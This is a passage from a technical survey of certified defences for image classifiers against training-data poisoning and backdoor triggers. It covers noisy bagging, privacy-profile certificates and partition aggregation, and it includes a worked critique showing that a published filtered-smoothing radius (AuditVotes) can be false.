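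Without feature noise, every bag with a poisoned example has a total variation of 1, and the certificate covers at most 305 images at the same vote. RAB certifies none at σ = 0.5, because moving a single image by a distance of 1 exceeds its radius of 0.64. It would need σ = 16.8 to cover 462 images, with pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

### Adding the trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker also perturbs the test image, so the distance for a bag with s poisoned draws becomes √(s·ε_f² + ε_te²). Even a bag with no poisoned draws has a positive divergence, so the defender needs more noise.

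One of the backdoor experiments uses MNIST-17, which has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7. If an attacker poisons 2% of the images (260), with k = 100, σ = 1 and both distances limited to 1, the average bag contains two poisoned draws and the total variation bound is 0.59. Because this bound exceeds one half, total variation cannot certify even a unanimous vote. The hockey-stick divergence of order about 4 certifies the prediction if at least 95.4% of the models agree.

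The grouped bound also has a version for Rényi divergences, which averages exp((α − 1)·D_α) over the groups and then takes the logarithm. The table compares the divergences on both examples.

| Divergence | MNIST, features only: images covered at a 90% vote | MNIST-17 backdoor: vote needed at 2% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best hockey-stick order | 462 | 95.4% |
| Total variation | 462 | Impossible |
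| Best Rényi order | About 175 | 98.6% |
| KL | 153 | 98.7% |

In the MNIST example, the Rényi certificates cover fewer images than bagging without noise does. Total variation is at most 1, so a badly poisoned bag adds no more than its own probability to the bound. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the average includes the full value for each poisoned bag. One poisoned draw gives a KL divergence of 2, which is four times what a tie requires.

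### What the experiments found

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models per setting for MNIST and MNIST-17, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and a version with only airplanes and birds. All test images share the same models, so one unlucky batch could make many certificates false at once. They therefore divided a total failure probability of 0.001 among all test images and classes. On CIFAR-10, even a unanimous vote then proves a vote share of only about 98%. With bags of 1,000 images and an attacker who can change poisoned images freely, that is enough to certify a prediction against about 32 poisoned images out of 50,000.

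The clearest gain was against backdoors. On MNIST-17, RAB certified nothing beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the new method still certified more than 45% of test images at 2%. RAB was unlikely to do well in this comparison because, with σ = 1 and 10,000 models, its formula covers at most seven poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set, even if all the models agree. If 95.4% of the models agreed, it would need σ = 9.6 to cover 260 images, or 2%.

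For attacks on features alone, they compared three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation on MNIST. Uniform noise was competitive only for L1 limits with less than about 1.2% poisoning. Laplace noise slightly beat Gaussian noise, but only for L1 limits with at least 1.5% poisoning. Yang and colleagues had found much the same when only the test image changes, with uniform noise working best for L1 changes and Gaussian noise for L2 and L-infinity changes.

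### When plain bagging is better

On clean data, bagging without noise was always more accurate. The advantage of adding noise also disappears quickly as the attacker's per-image limit grows. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, the certificate covered many more poisoned images than plain bagging at ε_f = 1, but at ε_f = 2 the two nearly coincided. Likewise, in the worked example, doubling ε_f to 2 reduces the number of images covered from 462 to 320, compared with 305 for plain bagging at the same vote.

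Smaller bags also limit the poison. Reducing k from 100 to 30 would raise plain bagging's limit from 305 to about 1,010 images if the vote stayed at 90%, a far larger gain than the noise provides. But models trained on 30 digits agree less often than models trained on 100. Rose and Oprea say they do not understand the trade-off between subsampling and noise very well, and the best combination probably depends on how quickly accuracy falls with each.

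Attacks on labels favour plain bagging even more. If the attacker can change labels and the defender adds no label noise, a changed label is visible in every bag that contains it, so the total variation for such a bag is 1 and the feature noise does not help. The experiments therefore kept each label with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaced it with a random other label. A poisoned draw with a new label and features moved by 2σ then has a total variation of 0.86 with two classes and 0.95 with ten, compared with 1 under plain bagging.

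With ten classes, the defender mislabels 10% of the training examples and gains very little. In joint attacks on features and labels, the noise helped only on the two-class datasets. On MNIST-17, with strong feature and label noise, the certificates covered up to 3.5% poisoning.

### Where the bound is exact

The grouped bound loses nothing if the noisy bag reveals which examples the defender drew, since the list U then adds no information. Plain bagging meets this condition when all the clean and poisoned examples are distinct. A prediction is then certified if and only if

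p_A − p_B > 2·( 1 − (1 − m/n)^k ),

which is the certificate of Jia and colleagues.

Feature noise makes it harder to tell which examples are in the bag. Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 1, the defender draws one of them and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and the attacker raises both numbers by 1. The grouped bound on total variation is 0.383, but the true value is 0.341. The true value is lower because a noisy value near 1 could come from the second number before the attack or from the first one after it.

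For images, the loss is probably small. Two training images at an L2 distance of 5 are ten standard deviations apart when σ = 0.5, so one can almost always tell which image a noisy copy came from. The loss would be larger with more noise or with training images that are closer together.

Rose and Oprea also reproduce BagFlip's certificates exactly, so the two methods' certificates are equally loose. They are loose because BagFlip calculates its bound as if the training algorithm could see the list of drawn examples, which its models never do. Rose and Oprea's formula takes much less computation. For an attacker who can change ε_f of an image's d features, the computation grows like k²ε_f², compared with d³ + k²d² for BagFlip. The formula also allows different noise for labels and features, whereas BagFlip can certify label changes only if features and labels take the same number of values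 and share the same noise.

For label-flipping attacks, the framework gives exact bounds in the setting Rosenfeld studied, but estimating the votes requires training an ensemble. For models trained by linear regression, Rosenfeld's earlier method has a formula that gives looser bounds but doesn't require an ensemble.

### Trade-off functions and defences with several steps

Differential privacy offers another way to certify layered noise, because privacy researchers have long had to combine the effects of many noisy steps. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu et al., 2024) makes the connection exact for defences with several steps at test time. It describes the whole defence by one trade-off function T, the reversed curve of worst votes. After any allowed attack, A's vote is at least T(1 − p_A).

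For a single Gaussian step and an attack of r standard deviations, this gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r), the bound of Cohen and colleagues. For several Gaussian steps, the distances combine like the sides of a right triangle:

r = √( r₁² + r₂² + … ).

For example, a defence could use one noisy copy of an image to select a region and a second to classify that region. If both copies have σ = 1, together they contain as much information about the image as a single copy with σ = 0.71, so the certified radius at a vote of 90% is 1.282/√2 = 0.906.

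This rule works because a sum of Gaussian log-likelihood ratios is again Gaussian. For most other combinations, such as noisy training followed by a noisy test image, the combined trade-off function exists in theory but has no usable formula.

### Privacy profiles from training to test

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, which Saxena and colleagues posted in May 2026, replaces the trade-off function with the privacy profile, which a computer can combine numerically. The threat model may consist of several parts, each with its own profile δ_i(ε). A prediction is certified if, for every part i,

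max over ε of e^(−ε)·( p_A − δ_i(ε) ) + max over ε of e^(−ε)·( 1 − p_B − δ_i(ε) ) > 1.

The first term is a lower bound on A's vote after the attack, and the second is one minus an upper bound on B's. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when A's lower bound is above B's upper bound. Checking each part separately avoids the loss that a single profile for the whole threat model can cause.

To combine steps, the certifier works with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which privacy researchers call the privacy loss. The losses of independent steps add up, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the individual distributions. Saxena and colleagues put each distribution on a grid and use Google's differential privacy library to combine them. The library always rounds in the direction that makes the resulting profile an upper bound, so the certificate stays valid.

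Unlike Rose and Oprea, who randomise the data and allow any training algorithm, Saxena and colleagues mostly randomise the training algorithm. Their main threat model is an attacker who adds or removes whole examples. This suits cases where the attacker can submit anything to a dataset, but it ignores any limit on how much each example can change.

The certificates cover limited changes to training images in one special case, where Gaussian noise is added to the images before private training starts. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked datasets then agree with probability 1 − w, where w is the total variation between them, and the privacy profile is multiplied by w. If one image moves by 0.2 and σ = 0.2, w is 0.38. If K images move by r each, the dataset moves by r√K, and w must be computed from that distance.

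### Partition aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into N separate buckets, trains one model per bucket and takes a vote. It involves no randomness, but Saxena and colleagues treat it as a procedure that picks one bucket at random. An attacker who alters R buckets then changes a share R/N of the probability completely and leaves the rest alone. If δ_b is the profile of the noise on the test image, the combined profile is

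δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε) for ε ≥ 0.

Without test noise, the condition becomes p_A − p_B > 2R/N. It has the same form as the bagging certificate, with R/N in place of the probability that a bag contains poison.

With test noise, poisoning the training data and perturbing the test image both reduce the same margin. Suppose there are 100 buckets and two classes, and class A receives 90% of the vote. If the attacker alters ten buckets, the worst case is that all ten voted for A and now vote for B. A received 88.9% of the vote from the other 90 buckets, and it keeps its lead as long as that share stays above 55.6%. The certified L2 radius for the test image falls from 1.28σ to 1.08σ. It is 0.50σ with 30 altered buckets and zero with 40.

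The formula counts a replaced example as one changed bucket, which is correct if an example's position in the dataset determines its bucket. Rose and Oprea point out that if a hash of the example's content determines the bucket, replacing an example can remove the old one from one bucket and add the new one to another. R then has to count both buckets.

### Private training with DP-SGD

Besides adding noise to each update, DP-SGD shortens each example's gradient to a length of at most 1, which limits any one example's influence on a step. Saxena and colleagues used it to fine-tune image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. The noise had a standard deviation of 3. Batches averaged 128 examples, so each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images had a probability of 0.00256 of entering a given batch.

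For one step, the worst attack that adds some examples and removes others reduces to two one-dimensional distributions. Each is a mixture of Gaussians whose centres depend on how many added or removed examples are in the batch. Saxena and colleagues observed that, with this much noise, a step behaves almost like a single Gaussian step with standard deviation 3/0.00256, or about 1,170.

Eight epochs (passes through the CIFAR-10 training set) take 3,125 steps. Under this approximation, each added or removed example then shifts the whole training process by about 0.048 standard deviations, and R examples shift it by about 0.048R. A 90% vote in a two-class problem therefore certifies about 26 examples, compared with 39 for partition aggregation with 100 buckets. Longer training reduces the number of certified examples, to about 19 after 15 epochs, because the shift from each example grows with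 the square root of the number of steps.

For a backdoor attack, the training and test distances combine by the same right-triangle rule. With a 90% vote, the defence can tolerate 15 added or removed training examples together with a change of 1.06σ to the test input.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the profile method certified more test images than accounting with Rényi divergences did. An earlier Rényi certificate, by Liu and colleagues in 2023, wrongly assumed that R examples together shift a step by at most 1. Each example can shift it by 1, so certificates based on that assumption can be false.

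Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version for comparison, but it is very pessimistic because it treats the attack as if all R examples entered the batch whenever any of them does. For R = 20, a batch contains at least one of them with probability 5.0%, but two or more with probability only 0.12%. After eight epochs at a vote of 90%, the corrected certificate at order 1 covers three examples, compared with about 26 for the privacy profile.

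The choice of divergence accounts for less than half of that gap. Applying Rényi divergences directly to the worst-case pair for each step would cover about 21 examples, a loss of about a fifth, which is usual for Gaussian noise.

### Computing cost

Rényi divergences remain simpler to use than hockey-stick divergences. For each order, the certifier adds up one number per step, whatever the types of noise, without a grid or convolution. Hockey-stick divergences have closed formulas for bagging combined with Gaussian noise and random labels, but Laplace noise and DP-SGD require numerical convolution. Splitting R additions and removals into separate cases also requires computing R + 1 profiles.

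None of this computation involves the neural network, and the same profile can be used for every test image. Training takes far more computation. Rose and Oprea trained up to 10,000 models per setting, and certifying DP-SGD also requires many training runs. Partition aggregation trains only one model per bucket, each on a small part of the data.

*CRFL*, the 2021 certificate for federated learning, needs only one training run. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the shared model and classifies each test input by a vote among them. The certificate covers attackers who train on poisoned data and enlarge their updates to dominate the shared model, but only if they all attack in the same round.

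The saving comes with a certificate that covers less. *CRFL* uses only the KL divergence and compares clean and poisoned training for the same test input, so it sets no separate limit on how far a trigger may change that input. Saxena and colleagues, whose own certificates include a change to the test image, say RAB has the same gap.

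## Gaussian noise with rejected samples

The certificates so far count every noisy copy of the input, but some systems discard some copies and vote among the rest. A robot controller may reject sampled actions that break a safety rule, and an image classifier may ignore copies it is unsure about. *AuditVotes* (2025), a method for improving smoothed classifiers of graphs and images, keeps a noisy image only if the network's confidence in its label exceeds 0.9. It then calculates the certified radius from the vote shares among the kept copies, using the Gaussian formula of Cohen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, this raised the reported certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 from 41.0% to 67.1%, with no extra training.

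In September 2026, Khilji and colleagues showed that a radius computed this way can be false.

### A label change inside the claimed radius

Let s_A be the probability that the filter keeps a noisy copy and the base classifier labels it A, and define s_B the same way for label B. Let ζ be the probability that the filter keeps a copy. A's share of the vote among the kept copies is s_A/ζ. The Gaussian bound limits how fast the probability of a fixed set of noisy inputs can change as the input moves. Both s_A and ζ are probabilities of fixed sets, so the bound applies to each. It does not apply directly to s_A/ζ, which is not the probability of a fixed set and whose denominator can change along with s_A.

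Khilji and colleagues give a counterexample on the number line, with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy value z only if |z| ≥ 1. The base classifier returns A on the left and B on the right.

| | Input at −0.1 | Input at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and labelled A | 0.184 | 0.159 |
| Kept and labelled B | 0.136 | 0.159 |
| Kept in total | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| A's share of the kept copies | 0.576 | 0.500 |

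At −0.1, the ordinary formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. But the vote is tied at 0 and B wins beyond it, so the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

Without a filter, a shift of 0.1 can change a class's share of the vote by at most 0.040, the total variation between the two Gaussians. With the filter, A's share falls by 0.076. The probabilities of the two kept regions change by about 0.025 each, but dividing by 0.32, the probability of keeping a sample, roughly triples the effect.

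No correction factor can make the formula valid if the certifier has only the shares among kept copies. If the filter keeps only values with |z| of at least 3, an input where A has 90% of the kept votes can be 0.33 from the label change, while the formula gives a radius of 1.28. The distance falls to 0.11 with a cut-off of 10 and approaches zero as the cut-off grows, so a 90% share alone is not enough to certify any positive radius.

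The claimed radius can also be wrong when the kept region is connected. Khilji and colleagues give an L-shaped region in which the label changes at a distance of 0.01, inside the claimed radius of 0.0103.

### Where the published proof fails

The proof in *AuditVotes* uses a half-space whose probability equals A's share among the kept copies, and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to the event "kept and labelled A". The lemma requires this event to be at least as probable as the half-space, but the event's probability, s_A, is smaller than A's share whenever the filter discards anything. In the counterexample, the proof would imply that at least 53.6% of the copies are still kept and labelled A after the shift, but the filter keeps only 31.7% in total.

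Khilji and colleagues examine only the theorem for images. The theorem for graphs also fails, because it uses the noise probabilities from before filtering. Suppose the noise flips every possible edge with probability 0.4, and the classifier returns B if one particular edge is present and A otherwise. The filter keeps every noisy graph without that edge and, based on their other edges, about 71% of those with it. If the original graph lacks the edge, the classifier returns A for 67.8% of the kept graphs. The theorem guarantees that A's share will be at least 51.7% after an attacker adds the edge, but the true share is 48.4%.

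### Counting the discarded copies

The simplest valid certificate applies the exact Gaussian bound to the joint probabilities s_A and s_B, which do belong to fixed sets. The radius is

r = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B) ).

Inside this radius, s_A stays above s_B. Dividing both by ζ preserves their order, so A also wins among the kept copies. The certificate works for any filter, as long as the filter and the base classifier treat a given noisy input the same way regardless of which original input the noise was added to.

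In the counterexample, the joint-mass radius is ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which equals the true distance. No certificate that uses only s_A and s_B can do better, because the classifier could always assign A to one half-line and B to the opposite one, and reject the gap between them.

The certifier must count the discarded copies in the denominator. If the filter keeps 3,000 of 10,000 copies and 2,700 of those are labelled A, the estimate of s_A is 0.27. If the certifier instead draws copies until the filter has kept a fixed number, it needs a different confidence bound.

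Treating rejection as one more output is an older idea. Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, trained a rejector for copies on which a pretrained classifier was unsure, and certified the combined system. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) also builds rejection into the smoothed classifier and derives two L2 radii for it.

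### Convex sets keep the ordinary radius

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If the filter keeps a convex set, such as all images whose pixel values lie within given limits, the certifier can use the shares among kept copies directly in the ordinary formula.

The reason is a privacy theorem from *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism* (Gopi, Lee and Liu, 2022). It applies to two distributions on the same convex set, with densities proportional to exp(−F₁) and exp(−F₂). If F₁ and F₂ both curve upwards at a rate of at least μ, and their difference has a slope of at most G, then the privacy profile between the distributions is no larger than that between two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are G/√μ apart.

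For filtered Gaussian noise, F₁ and F₂ are the squared distances from the clean and the attacked input, divided by 2σ². Both have curvature 1/σ², and their difference is linear with slope ‖δ‖/σ². The equivalent Gaussians are therefore ‖δ‖/σ apart, the same as without a filter. Filtering doesn't increase any hockey-stick divergence, so the exact bound still holds.

Confidence filters tend to keep sets of the wrong shape because they discard copies near the boundary between two classes and keep those on either side, as in the counterexample. Instead of discarding a rejected copy, a system that must avoid certain outputs can move it to an allowed point by a fixed rule. The usual certificate still applies because the rule acts after the noise is added.

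### A limit on the spread of the kept copies

For other sets, Khilji and colleagues bound the Rényi divergence between P_K and Q_K, the distributions of the kept copies before and after the attack. Let ζ(c) be the probability of keeping a copy when the noise is centred at c, and define

g(t) = ‖x + tδ‖²/(2σ²) + log ζ(x + tδ).

The attack moves the centre from t = 0 to t = 1. Multiplying out the densities gives

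D_α(Q_K‖P_K) = ( g(α) − α·g(1) + (α − 1)·g(0) ) / (α − 1).

The right-hand side depends on how strongly g curves. The second derivative of g is the variance of the kept copies along δ, multiplied by ‖δ‖²/σ⁴. If that variance is at most Λσ² in every direction, then

D_α(Q_K‖P_K) ≤ αΛ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

This is Λ times the unfiltered Gaussian value. The certifier can therefore compute the Rényi radius of Li and colleagues from the shares among kept copies and divide it by √Λ.

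The variance limit must hold at every centre the calculation uses, and for order α these extend to α times the attack distance. Measuring the spread of the kept copies around the clean input is therefore not enough, and in practice the limit has to be proved from the shape of the filter. If the filter keeps only samples from a set of diameter D, no variance can exceed D²/4, so Λ = D²/(4σ²) always works.

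In the counterexample, the variance peaks at 2.52 when the input is 0, because the filter removes the middle of the distribution. With Λ = 2.52, the KL radius is 0.096, a little below the joint-mass radius of 0.1.

### Two bands

The order can also be reversed. In one example, the noise is in the plane with σ = 1, and a filter keeps only points whose second coordinate is between 0.9 and 1 or between −1 and −0.9. The classifier labels the lower band A and the upper band B. The input is at (0, −0.1), so by symmetry the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

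The filter keeps only 5.1% of the copies. A's joint probability is 0.0278 and B's is 0.0230, and A has 54.7% of the kept votes. The certificates give these radii:

| Calculation | Radius |
|---|---|
| Ordinary formula with kept shares | 0.119 (false) |
| Joint mass | 0.041 |
| Covariance limit with forward KL | 0.095 |
| True distance | 0.100 |

Forward KL is D(P_K‖Q_K), with the clean distribution first. The covariance limit is Λ = 1 because the filter leaves the first coordinate unchanged and the second coordinate always lies between −1 and 1.

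The joint-mass bound is sharp for the two numbers it uses, but those numbers don't specify where the filter keeps copies. In the bound's worst case, A covers everything more than 1.91 below the input and B covers everything more than 2.00 above it. The kept copies would then have a variance of 5.5 in that direction, which the covariance limit of 1 rules out. The divergence certificate is stronger because it uses this limit, though only loosely.

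Most of the remaining gap comes from rounding the variance up to 1. The variance along the second coordinate never exceeds 0.902, and using this bound instead gives a KL radius of 0.0999 at order 1.

The example also shows that a covariance limit preserves less of the Gaussian guarantee than convexity does. Every Rényi divergence here is at most its value for unfiltered Gaussian noise, so all the Rényi bounds hold. But the exact Gaussian bound fails, because A's share falls by 0.047 over a distance at which the total variation between the Gaussians is only 0.040.

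### A filter with a proven limit

To test the covariance certificate on a neural network, Khilji and colleagues built a filter whose limit they could prove. It projects each noisy copy of the image onto one fixed direction, adds a constant, and keeps the copy if the absolute value of the result is between 0.0625 and 0.25. With noise of σ = 0.25, the kept values vary no more than the noise, so Λ = 1. They chose the direction and the constant on CIFAR-10 training images, then tested on all 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of the same kind. The table shows how many images each method certified correctly.

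| Certificate | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mass | 725 | 417 | 0 |
| Covariance, forward KL | 829 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance, KL at order 1 | 888 | 698 | 329 |
| Covariance, best Rényi order | 892 | 713 | 381 |
| No filter, exact bound | 948 | 814 | 529 |

The filter never keeps more than 49% of the copies. With 100,000 samples per image, even a unanimous vote among the kept copies gives a joint-mass radius of at most about 0.44, which explains the zero at radius 0.5.

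Forward KL stops at 0.294 for a different reason. A forward divergence of only log 2 is enough to turn a unanimous vote into a tie, however many samples the certifier draws. The order-1 divergence takes the shifted distribution as its first argument, and the divergence needed to reach a tie grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity. The original analysis used forward KL, and the Rényi results come from a later calculation on the same counts, with no further network runs.

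The comparison shows that the covariance certificate can be much better than joint mass, but it gives no reason to use this filter. Accuracy was almost the same with the filter (63.2%) as without it (63.0%). Because the filter runs before the network, it avoids more than half of the network calls, but unfiltered smoothing with the same reduced number of calls still certified 945, 806 and 522 images.

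### The confidence filter of AuditVotes

Khilji and colleagues also reran the network released with *AuditVotes*, using its confidence threshold of 0.9 and σ = 0.25. They added CIFAR-10.1, another newer test set. The figures are for an L2 radius of 0.5.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies kept, on average | 49% | 35% |
| Claimed by the published formula | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Certified with joint mass | 32.0% | 17.5% |
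| Certified without a filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

So with a valid certificate, the filter reduces certified accuracy. The covariance certificate cannot be used here because nobody has proved a variance bound for the region where this network is confident.

A gap between two certificates does not prove that the larger one is false, so they also searched for small changes to images that would alter the label within the claimed radius. They picked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the network's outputs, and the published formula gave 107 of them a positive radius. For twelve of these, the search found a change that altered the label at 86% to 99% of the claimed radius. They confirmed all twelve with fresh samples, with a total failure probability of 0.001. In one case, the network labelled an image "horse" with a lead of 95 percentage points among the kept copies. After a change of length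 0.467, inside the claimed radius of 0.474, "deer" led by 24 points.

A separate search on CIFAR-10 shows how much the share of kept samples can change. Of a million noisy copies of one image, the filter kept 52,295 labelled "horse" and 965 labelled "dog". After a change of length 0.458, within the claimed radius of 0.510, it kept 7,182 labelled "horse" and 17,611 labelled "dog". Khilji and colleagues chose this image because its filtered and unfiltered labels differed, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. One attack found the twelve in 128, and a stronger attack might find more.

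In simulated control tasks where the allowed actions formed unions of rectangles, the ordinary formula gave a radius that extended past a label change in all 448 states tested. The joint-mass radius never did, and it typically covered 77% of the distance to the label change.

Finally, they tried nine confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.975 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the joint-mass certificate. The best was 0, which keeps every copy, and a test on the other 9,000 test images confirmed this. They tested only one trained network, and a network trained for use with the filter might benefit from it.
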